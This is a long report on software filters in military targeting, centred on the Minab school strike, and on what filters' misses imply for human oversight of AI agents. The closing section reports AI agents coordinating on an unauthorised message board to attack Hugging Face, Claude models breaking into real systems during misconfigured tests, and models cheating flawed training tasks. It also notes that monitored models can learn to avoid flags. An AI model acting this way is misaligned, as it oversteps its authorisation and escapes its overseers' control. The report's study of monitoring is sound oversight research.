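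Nearly all the information about the internal failures, including the unconnected tool, the bypassed warnings and the expectations of Maven, comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg and CNN interviewed their own sources and describe compatible problems, which makes the account of the outdated entry quite credible. The claim about reliance on Maven is less well supported because it comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources, and some officials may have preferred to blame software or an earlier generation of analysts.

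Death tolls differ by up to about 20.

| Killed | Source of the count | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 | Not specified, March | The Intercept |
| At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials, March | Livingstone |
| At least 165 | Not specified, March | NPR |
| 156, including 120 pupils | Minab's prosecutor, April | DeCamp |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg, autumn | The Straits Times |
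| At least 157, with 95 wounded | Airwars, updated in October | Airwars |

Of these counts, only the prosecutor's has a full breakdown. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Later counts are close to this total, so the higher figures from March probably included some people twice or some who turned out to be alive. The prosecutor's figure of 120 and Bloomberg's of 123 may differ because the prosecutor counted pupils and Bloomberg counted children.

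In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The mission's findings are not binding.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In October Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Officially, the Pentagon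 said the investigation was still going on.

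## How reviewers behave when a filter chooses what they see

Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. Experiments suggest this was a common mistake. They show fairly clearly that when software marks some items, people are more likely to miss others, and that a wrong label misleads even specialists. There is less evidence for other effects of filters on judgment, and much of it comes from hospitals.

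American commanders still decide whether to attack. But where Maven is in use, the people who advise them increasingly work from a list produced by software, and it is often unclear who chose the software's settings.

### A nuclear device beside a marked tank

In the 1990s the US Army was considering helmet displays that would point soldiers towards targets. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested the idea on 16 people, half of them Army personnel. Each sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. Participants also had to press a button whenever a moving bar passed a mark, which is a little like an analyst having to keep up with chat messages.

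In two of every 20 searches, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants to report it ahead of anything else and made it stand out more than the other targets, but no arrow pointed to it. Participants found the device 72 percent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and 53 percent when near a marked tank. The arrows were otherwise very useful, as people found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones.

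The share of devices that people missed therefore rose from 28 to 47 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The arrow may not explain all of it, though. The marked target was always a tank and the unmarked one always a soldier, and a tank might attract attention without an arrow. Each search also ended when the participant reported one object, and because the arrow led people to the tank sooner, they had probably looked at less of the terrain by then. Reviewers who have to keep looking after their first find might miss fewer devices.

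In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, aided by cues that were right either every time or 75 percent of the time. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

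Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, measured how much cues help people search. They asked 25 volunteers to find one object among 32 built from toy bricks and placed around a room. The search took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.9 seconds with an arrow pointing to the object, and errors fell from about 19 to 7 percent. A picture of the object, with no hint of its location, saved only about a second. The arrow was always right, but the researchers suspected that some people followed it without checking that the object matched.

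In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested cues that were sometimes wrong, with 56 people and 48 objects. Early results from this line of work suggested that people became less accurate when the cue was wrong.

### Advice about aircraft and mammograms

The largest experiment tested advice about a single item. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

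Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, counting rounds in which the recommendation already agreed with them. If half the recommendations were wrong, about half would have contradicted the participant's first answer, so people would have given way in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in training, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

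People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to defer to it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Estimates for the most knowledgeable and experienced people are uncertain because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

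Changing an answer after AI advice is not necessarily a mistake, and these participants had good reason to accept help. In five practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than tossing a coin. Those who got every practice round right later changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Trained analysts should therefore be less likely to change their answers.

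Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

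### How closely the experiments resemble analysts' work

The experiment with the nuclear device most resembles Maven's early use, when the software drew boxes on video that analysts could see in full. The experiment measured only what people miss in the pictures they are given, so its results don't cover anything a filter has already withheld.

Every search in that experiment also contained at least one target, and the rare target appeared in a tenth of them. An analyst may look at hundreds of images without finding anything, and may work shifts of up to 12 hours, while the experimental session lasted two and a half. Both differences probably make misses more common in real work. On the other hand, analysts have more training than most participants, can often reopen an image, and may have to answer for a mistake.

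Horowitz and Kahn note that experiments on automation bias rarely involve military tasks. They defend testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, but suggest that future studies test people who work in national security. Their participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, whereas Maven's users see the box first and may never form an independent opinion to compare with the label.

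### How a filter can influence judgment

A filter can change what reviewers notice, how they interpret it, and how well they search without help. Researchers have tested some of these effects much better than others.

The search experiments are good evidence that reviewers direct their attention to the items a filter flags. This habit makes them more likely to miss a target that the filter hasn't flagged. It may be hardest to resist when the flags are usually right, because following them is then a sensible use of time.

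The mammography results are strong evidence that a wrong label can change an expert's reading of an image. Labels have also played a part in deaths. In 2003, failures in the system that Patriot missile batteries used to identify aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. People can apply such labels without an algorithm too, as the crew in Uruzgan did when they called the passengers "military-aged males."

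Hospital studies show that a ranked list changes how long a case waits. Rank may also affect how dangerous an item seems, because an analyst expects the top item to be dangerous and the 300th to be less so. This has not been tested on military analysts.

**Reviewers come to see unflagged areas as safe.** The best evidence is from breast screening. In a study published in 2004, Alberdi and colleagues compared 20 readers who saw a computer's marks on mammograms with 19 who read the same mammograms without them. The readers with the marks found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, so the result does not show that the software did more harm than good in ordinary use. The radiologists in Singapore, who often deleted the software's findings but hardly ever added one,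 may also have seen unflagged areas as safe.

**Reviewers get worse at searching unaided.** A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this can happen quickly. Four centres had introduced software that marks possible growths. In colonoscopies performed without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. Whether imagery analysts lose skill in the same way is unknown, but they would get less practice if software did most of the searching.

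### "Accept, accept, accept"

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Katrina Manson objects that the work leading up to that call now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it. Her example is an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He had little idea why the software had flagged them.

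The targeter could have accepted a run of flags while still checking each one. If 95 percent of flags are right, a perfect reviewer will accept three in a row 86 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent if half are right. To judge the targeter, one would need to know how many of the flags he accepted were wrong and what accepting them meant. In the Maven Smart System, an analyst can confirm that a box contains a launcher without deciding that anybody should attack it.

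The volume of work better supports Manson's concern. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267, according to Kraus. GZERO Media repeats the claim that Maven can now process 5,000 a day. If 20 people, the size of the cell in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, each worked a 12-hour shift, they could spend 54 minutes on each of 267 targets but less than three minutes on each of 5,000. A command could avoid this by assigning more people to checking, but it would lose some of the labour saving that the Army values in the software.

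Kraus concludes from Manson's reporting that Maven keeps a person in the process but gives them a smaller role, which narrows the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

Shelby Pierson, the former NGA director for analysis, describes almost the opposite problem. She writes that in early January 2026 American analysts still mostly scanned images, identified objects and assessed changes by hand, and treated software as advisory even when it performed better than they did. She attributes this partly to professional pride and worry about what an analyst is for if a machine detects things first. She also thinks it is a reasonable response to the rules, which hold analysts personally responsible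 for judgments that may lead to military action.

Manson and Pierson are probably describing different workplaces. An artillery targeter wants to hit something before it moves, while many intelligence analysts write assessments that others will scrutinise for months. Pierson knows the agency far better than most outsiders, but she also wants much wider use of automation, which gives her a reason to stress how little there is. Even by her account, Maven's users went from scanning everything to supervising software. The evidence suggests that this change has gone furthest in targeting and much less far in the rest of intelligence analysis.

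Pierson would go further, making machine detection the default and requiring analysts to justify searching by hand, so that they could concentrate on meaning and consequences. People can't search most of the imagery anyway, so this would often be an improvement. But she treats triage as separate from judgment, and the two overlap. When an Israeli analyst decided that a Hamas exercise deserved a warning, she was choosing what others should pay attention to, and that choice was the most valuable part of her work. Requiring analysts to justify a manual search would also discourage the searches most likely to reveal what the software misses.

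### Who chooses the settings

Different people usually choose the classes a detector recognises, the threshold for a flag and the order in which flags appear, and often they will never see the results.

Developers and their government customers largely settle a detector's classes when they decide how to label the training images. The right classes depend on the purpose. Pierson points out that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while somebody choosing targets may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, because the difference can matter legally and affect the risk of escalation. A detector built for the analyst could therefore mislead the person choosing targets even when its labels are correct. This problem is harder to fix because secrecy rules often prevent developers from seeing the images they need to retrain a model.

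Who sets the thresholds varies by system. Officers reportedly set Lavender's, and a company that sells detections to NGA sets its own. Elsewhere, staffing levels may effectively determine them. It is not publicly known who sets the thresholds in Maven.

Commanders influence priorities by saying what they need to know, but somebody must turn a request such as "find the launchers" into a ranking. If a formula produces the ranking, an officer can ask how much weight it gives to distance or to the type of weapon. If a language model ranks the targets, the only written criteria to inspect may be the instructions somebody typed.

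It is also unclear whether commanders know any of these settings. Pierson writes that there is limited doctrine on handling a model's confidence scores and uncertainty, and that no single authority is responsible for integrating computer vision across American surveillance. An investigator can ask an analyst why she accepted a false detection, but it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a launcher that scored just below the threshold, because the person who set the threshold made no decision about that launcher.

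Knowing what share of targets the filter and analysts find together matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a valley contains a launcher, and the filter and analysts together find 63 percent of launchers. If they report none, the chance that one is there falls to 27 percent (0.5 × 0.37 ÷ (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5)). If unfamiliar terrain has cut the share they find to 27 percent, the chance falls only to 42 percent. The commander receives the same report in both cases, but in the second it does little to justify sending troops through the valley.

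## How to check what a filter discards

An agency can measure its filter's precision by reviewing the flagged items, but to measure recall it also has to find out what the filter discarded. In the example of the 100,000 satellite tiles, the filter discards 99,630, 30 of which contain targets.

### How retraining can make a blind spot worse

Developers who retrain a detector only on reviewed flags can make it worse in a way that looks like progress.

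Suppose 60 of the 100 targets are launchers in the open and 40 are under nets, and the filter flags 54 of the exposed launchers and 16 of the hidden ones. The confirmed flags will include more than three exposed launchers for every hidden one, although the real ratio is three to two. If the developers also use discarded tiles as examples of harmless ground, the 24 hidden launchers that the filter missed will be mislabelled in the training data, and retraining will push the filter to score such launchers even lower.

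If the new version finds only eight of the hidden launchers but raises half as many false alarms, its precision rises from 19 to 29 percent while its recall falls from 70 to 62 percent. The change would look like a clear improvement to analysts.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75 percent

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic measurement of what a search misses. Blair and Maron tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for chosen words. The database held nearly 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from a lawsuit. Blair (1996) later disclosed in *STAIRS Redux* that the lawsuit was a $237 million dispute over the building of the San Francisco area's BART railway.

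Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers said they needed to defend the case.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the remaining material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that they came from the samples. Across the 40 requests measured, the searches had found an average of 20 percent of the relevant documents. This figure is a maximum because Blair and Maron did not sample most of the database.

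The lawyers knew the case well, but they saw only what the searches returned, and 79 percent of that was relevant. Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers had confused precision with recall, but their test was inconclusive.

Many of the missing documents used different words from the search terms. People who might have been to blame for an accident tended to call it a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". One device appeared under five names, and the evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing these names before they ran out of time. Similarly, a detector trained on exposed launchers can miss one under a net.

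According to Blair, IBM had claimed recall of 80 to 90 percent based on internal studies. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on document search, objected that the measured 20 percent was typical of working systems and even fairly good. If so, many other users were probably overconfident too. The BART case had already been settled, partly because the defendant had convinced the other side that it had better command of the documents.

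The evaluation took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

### Sampling the discard pile

Law firms now use software that scores documents, and they commonly check it with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed material. The manual for Relativity, a widely used program, calls this proportion the "error rate of the discard pile" (*Review validation statistics*).

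Elusion is easy to mistake for the miss rate. In the tile example, elusion is 30 ÷ 99,630, or 0.03 percent, but the filter missed 30 percent of the targets.

A random sample of 1,000 discarded tiles would contain no target about 74 percent of the time. Statisticians interpret such a clean sample by finding the highest elusion rate *p* at which a sample of *n* items would still have a 5 percent chance of being clean. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 1,000 tiles the limit is 0.3 percent, or about 300 missed targets among all the discarded tiles.

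| Tiles sampled | Chance of finding none if 30 are missed | Most missed targets a clean sample allows | Lowest filter recall it allows | Days of full review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86% | about 600 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 74% | about 300 | 19% | 2 |
| 2,395 | 48% | about 125 | 36% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 4% | about 30 | 70% | 20 |

Recall could therefore be as poor as the BART lawyers' even if a sample of 1,000 is clean. The table includes 2,395 because *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a typical sample size in legal work.

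Reviewing a sample of 10,000 tiles would take the analysts 20 days if they stopped reviewing flags. If they used only their 130 spare reviews a day, it would take 77 days, and the enemy might have changed its habits by then. If the filter misses 30 targets a day, the analysts should find about three in the sample. Three finds would show only that the filter misses somewhere between 6 and 87 targets a day, which puts its recall between 45 and 92 percent.

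Smaller samples are still worth taking. A sample of 1,000 with no targets in it is about 15 times as likely if the filter misses 30 targets as if it misses 300, so it is decent evidence against a major failure. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly says that legal samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. An agency should also combine the sample with what it already knows from test images. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that upper limits can cause problems when people reuse them in later calculations, for example if a planner hires staff to look for 300 launchers because 300 is the upper limit.

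The agency could find more targets per hour by sampling mostly from tiles just below the threshold. But a launcher the filter doesn't recognise at all will be near the bottom of the ranking, so part of the sample has to come from there.

### Targets that reviewers saw and rejected

An elusion test also does not measure mistakes by the people who review the flags. In the tile example, analysts wrongly reject seven flagged targets. Even if the test estimated the 30 discarded targets exactly, the calculated overall recall would be 63 ÷ (63 + 30), or 68 percent, instead of the true 63 percent.

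The gap can be much larger. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison based on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. One method used 24 reviewers and software that learned from their decisions. An elusion sample found nothing relevant in the discard pile, which implied recall of 100 percent. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how anyone had classified it, which gave a recall of 64 percent. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* explains that when reviewers wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from the mistake, which the elusion test could not detect.

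The 64 percent figure is rough because the expert judged only 73 of the 1,000 documents in his sample relevant. He also changed his mind about ten others after reading an AI system's reasons for including them. He may have missed their relevance at first, or a fluent argument may have misled him.

O'Halloran and colleagues had found a similar problem in 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. Compared with a wider blind check, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five of six topics and understated it on the sixth. On one topic, the test's recall estimate fell from 91 to 40 percent when an independent reviewer reread the same sample. With a sample of about 2,400, each additional relevant document adds roughly 70 to the estimated number missed, so a few disagreements between reviewers can change the result greatly. Two of the researchers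 had developed the rival tool that did better in this study, so they had an interest in discrediting the other product's test, but Redgrave's result is consistent with theirs.

The remedy is to sample accepted, rejected and unreviewed items together, and have them judged by someone who doesn't know which are which. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that an estimate of recall is valid only if these judgments are independent of the process under test. Judges in two large American cases, over assaults by Uber drivers and the price of insulin, have rejected plans to rely on elusion samples alone, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. An intelligence agency would also benefit from an adversary who pushes for stricter checks,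 but it has to create that role itself.

### Planted targets, second filters and unaided search

An agency can measure recall with much less work by planting tiles known to contain targets. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the agency planted 100 targets, the filter would flag about 70, and analysts could review those using one day's spare capacity. The recall estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, far smaller than that from a random sample of 10,000 discards. Planting targets would also test the analysts, provided they didn't know which ones were planted.

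Planted targets measure a filter's recall only for the kinds of target somebody thought to plant. They also have to look real. An army could park its own launchers under nets and photograph them from a satellite, but it can't do that with a type of enemy launcher it has never seen. Somebody must also remove every planted target before it reaches a person who might order an attack.

A second filter, built differently, can find things the agency did not think of. The overlap between the two filters also gives an estimate of the total number of targets. Suppose one finds 70 targets, the other finds 60, and 42 appear on both lists. The second filter has found 60 percent of the first one's targets. If their errors are independent, it has probably found 60 percent of all targets, which makes 100 in total (70 × 60 ÷ 42). If both struggle with camouflage nets, they will agree more often. With 54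 targets in common, the same formula gives only 78, and the agency will greatly underestimate how many it has missed. Filters from two companies may well share a blind spot if they were trained on the same pictures. Checking the second filter's additional flags could take about 320 reviews, or the spare capacity of two or three days.

Analysts can also search without the filter's scores, and the agency can compare what they find with what the filter found. A random sample of 500 discarded tiles would contain a missed target only about one time in seven, so analysts need to choose where to look, perhaps because of an informant's tip or an odd pattern of traffic. Because they don't choose these places at random, their search is a poor way to estimate recall. It is still useful for discovering types of target that the filter has no category for, and it keeps analysts in practice. It can be practical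 for large objects, since people searched 90,000 square kilometres of China for missile sites in about 57 hours.

### Expiry dates and records of what nobody saw

None of these checks would have caught the database entry behind the Minab school strike, because no filter had discarded it. An expiry date might have caught it. A site would lose its status as a target if nobody had confirmed it against new evidence within, say, two years. A list of 20,000 sites would need 10,000 checks a year, which would occupy about six analysts at an hour per check. The rule has to require a new picture, since reviewers in the Minab case reportedly kept revalidating the old entry. The tools that Palantir added afterwards to re-examine targets could help analysts decide which entries to check early.

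Keeping a log of discarded items takes even fewer resources. For each tile, the agency would record the score, the threshold, the software version and where to find the picture. At 100 bytes a tile, the log would grow by 10 megabytes a day, although keeping the pictures takes far more space. If the agency later learned of a missed launcher by other means, investigators could check whether its tile had scored just below the threshold or close to zero. A slightly lower threshold might fix the first problem, while the second would require new training data. Developers could also use the log to run a new version of the software on old discards.

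The Pentagon already requires similar record-keeping for code. Since 8 September 2026, teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules don't cover pictures that a filter withholds from an analyst.

A log of what a filter discards is useful only if somebody reads it, and it can't include a picture that no satellite took. It is also harder to keep when a language model summarises documents, because the summary may mention a document but leave out the sentence that matters.

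### What law and policy require

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Most of the United States' NATO allies are bound by the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

This duty mainly concerns the things an army intends to attack. It gives commanders a legal reason to check what a filter flags, but usually none to look for launchers it missed. Evidence about civilians is the exception, because a filter may rank a school's website or an analyst's correction so low that reviewers never see evidence they needed. Whether searching for such evidence counts as "feasible" depends on the time available and the software. The law sets no required level of recall, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in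 the Law of Targeting* that even the certainty needed to attack should not be treated as one fixed threshold.

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to use all available sources, describe the quality of those sources and explain their own uncertainty. An analyst could apply this to a filter by reporting its estimated recall alongside a finding of "no launchers". The directive leaves agencies to work out how to estimate recall.

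The Pentagon's rules on testing are firmer for weapons than for software that informs people. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, required realistic testing, but it probably would not cover a filter that only selects pictures for an analyst. A 2021 memo on AI more generally sets out six principles, including real-time monitoring, but it is not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or processing surveillance data. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The division that helps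 teach the memo's principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

The Pentagon has moved to approve counter-drone equipment faster. In a memo signed in September 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth told officials to reuse test results from other parts of the government and spared passive sensors from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued a corrected copy in November. The memo does not cover imagery filters. If the Pentagon reused test results for them too, it would need to check that the earlier tests covered similar terrain.

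NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing throughout a system's life, and Britain's defence ministry issued its own directive on dependable AI in 2024. Neither document specifies how many discarded items a unit should examine. Figures on how often American or allied forces examine them, if they do so at all, appear to be classified or unpublished.

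## What military triage suggests for the oversight of large volumes of AI output

Companies that use AI heavily now have a problem much like the Air Force's in 2010. AI systems write text and code faster than anyone can read it, and AI agents carry out long series of actions on computers with nobody watching. Many companies have responded as armed forces did, by using software to select what people look at.

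The arithmetic of missed targets is almost the same for these companies. They can reread their records and create test cases far more easily than an intelligence agency can. But they often use one AI model to monitor another of the same kind, and training can teach the monitored model to avoid being flagged.

### Code review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit proposed changes to a program, called pull requests, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges them into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

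Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the human review rates to the growing volume.

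| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

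The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat too, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But they point out that a merge rate means little if reviewers have become lenient, and somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it. A serious security flaw in one change out of 5,000 would hardly affect either figure.

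AI reviewers do not seem to have solved the volume problem in software development either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. In the survey, 89 percent of developers said they checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. Such checks catch false alarms but can't reveal bugs the AI reviewer did not mention.

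### From a drone feed to an agent's log

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI oversee the AI agents they use internally. A separate AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. Further filters may discard some flagged transcripts, and people judge the rest.

| Military surveillance | Oversight of AI | Main difference |
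|---|---|---|
| Sensor feed | Log of an agent's actions, or a queue of code changes | The company controls how much arrives |
| Object detector | Monitor model | The monitor may be the same model as the agent |
| Flag | Escalation to a person | Another AI model may screen it first |
| Discard pile | Output that nobody reads | The output often takes effect anyway |

In their paper, He and colleagues connect their results to warnings in automation research that people come to rely too much on machines they can't keep up with. The closer comparison with military surveillance is an inference from the evidence in both fields, not one of their findings.

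The comparison is weakest for the items that a filter discards. When a filter discards a satellite tile, usually no action follows. But unreviewed code can still go into the product, and an agent has already acted by the time a monitor of this kind reads its transcript. Missing a problem in AI oversight is therefore more like the Minab school strike, which went ahead because no reviewer stopped it.

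### How investigators chose what to read

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened.

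The investigators could read very little of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of words long or close to it. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for any contact with the message board and supplied a larger, overlapping set, after which METR significantly expanded and revised its report. The first search had selected transcripts that resembled wrongdoing OpenAI already knew about, so it was poorly suited to finding what else the agents had done.

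AI "analysis agents" then read the transcripts and messages and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings. That was far less than the original material, but still much more than three people could check in six days.

METR checked what its selection had left out. The stored data contained about 20 million entries, and the investigators kept the 1.2 million that began with a prefix the agents used for messages. They examined the rest with help from an OpenAI researcher and concluded that it did not look like deliberate communication. They also traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

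Even if all 100 messages had matched, the sample could not rule out a gap of up to about 3 percent. That is good coverage for this kind of investigation. But these checks test whether the investigators had the right records, and give little information about whether the analysis agents picked the right passages from them.

### Misses, staffing and random samples

The military lesson that applies most clearly to AI oversight is that reviewers can't correct a miss they never see. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test transcripts of harmful behaviour, but not how often those transcripts reach a person. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful transcripts, a later filter passes on 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of what they receive. People would catch about 65 percent of the harmful transcripts, but the company could publish the monitor's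 90 percent flag rate.

Reviewers also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses training environments, the practice tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Some of these tasks contain mistakes that let a model score well by cheating. Software flagged suspect tasks, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

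Staffing matters too. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than Anthropic could fix them. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Military commanders had resisted the equivalent step of collecting less video, and the enemy would not have paused while they caught up.

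The software company that He and colleagues studied instead began letting AI approve some pull requests when human review fell behind. Both cases suggest that the number of available reviewers affects how much people check, although neither account describes anyone raising a monitor's threshold because there were too few staff.

If a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a day, and 20 reviewers can each judge 50, the monitor can send them only one transcript in 10,000. Its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01 percent, close to the best rate the NSA claimed for SKYNET. Otherwise the company would have to hire more reviewers, raise the monitor's threshold or add another filter.

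The advice to sample discards applies only partly to AI output. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it later searched 481 million transcripts. It knows of four such incidents.

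If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample would need to include more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one incident. Sampling can show how often a monitor misses common problems, such as sloppy code, but it is nearly useless for finding a handful of disasters.

### Records that can be searched again

A company can find such incidents by searching its old logs, an option an agency doesn't have when no satellite took a picture. Anthropic began reviewing stored transcripts on 23 July and identified three of the incidents the next day.

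That search covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed involved internet access. It missed a separate batch, and a wider search later found the fourth incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The incident happened in January, but The Next Web notes that Anthropic didn't find it until August. The evidence was already available, but the first search was too narrow to include it.

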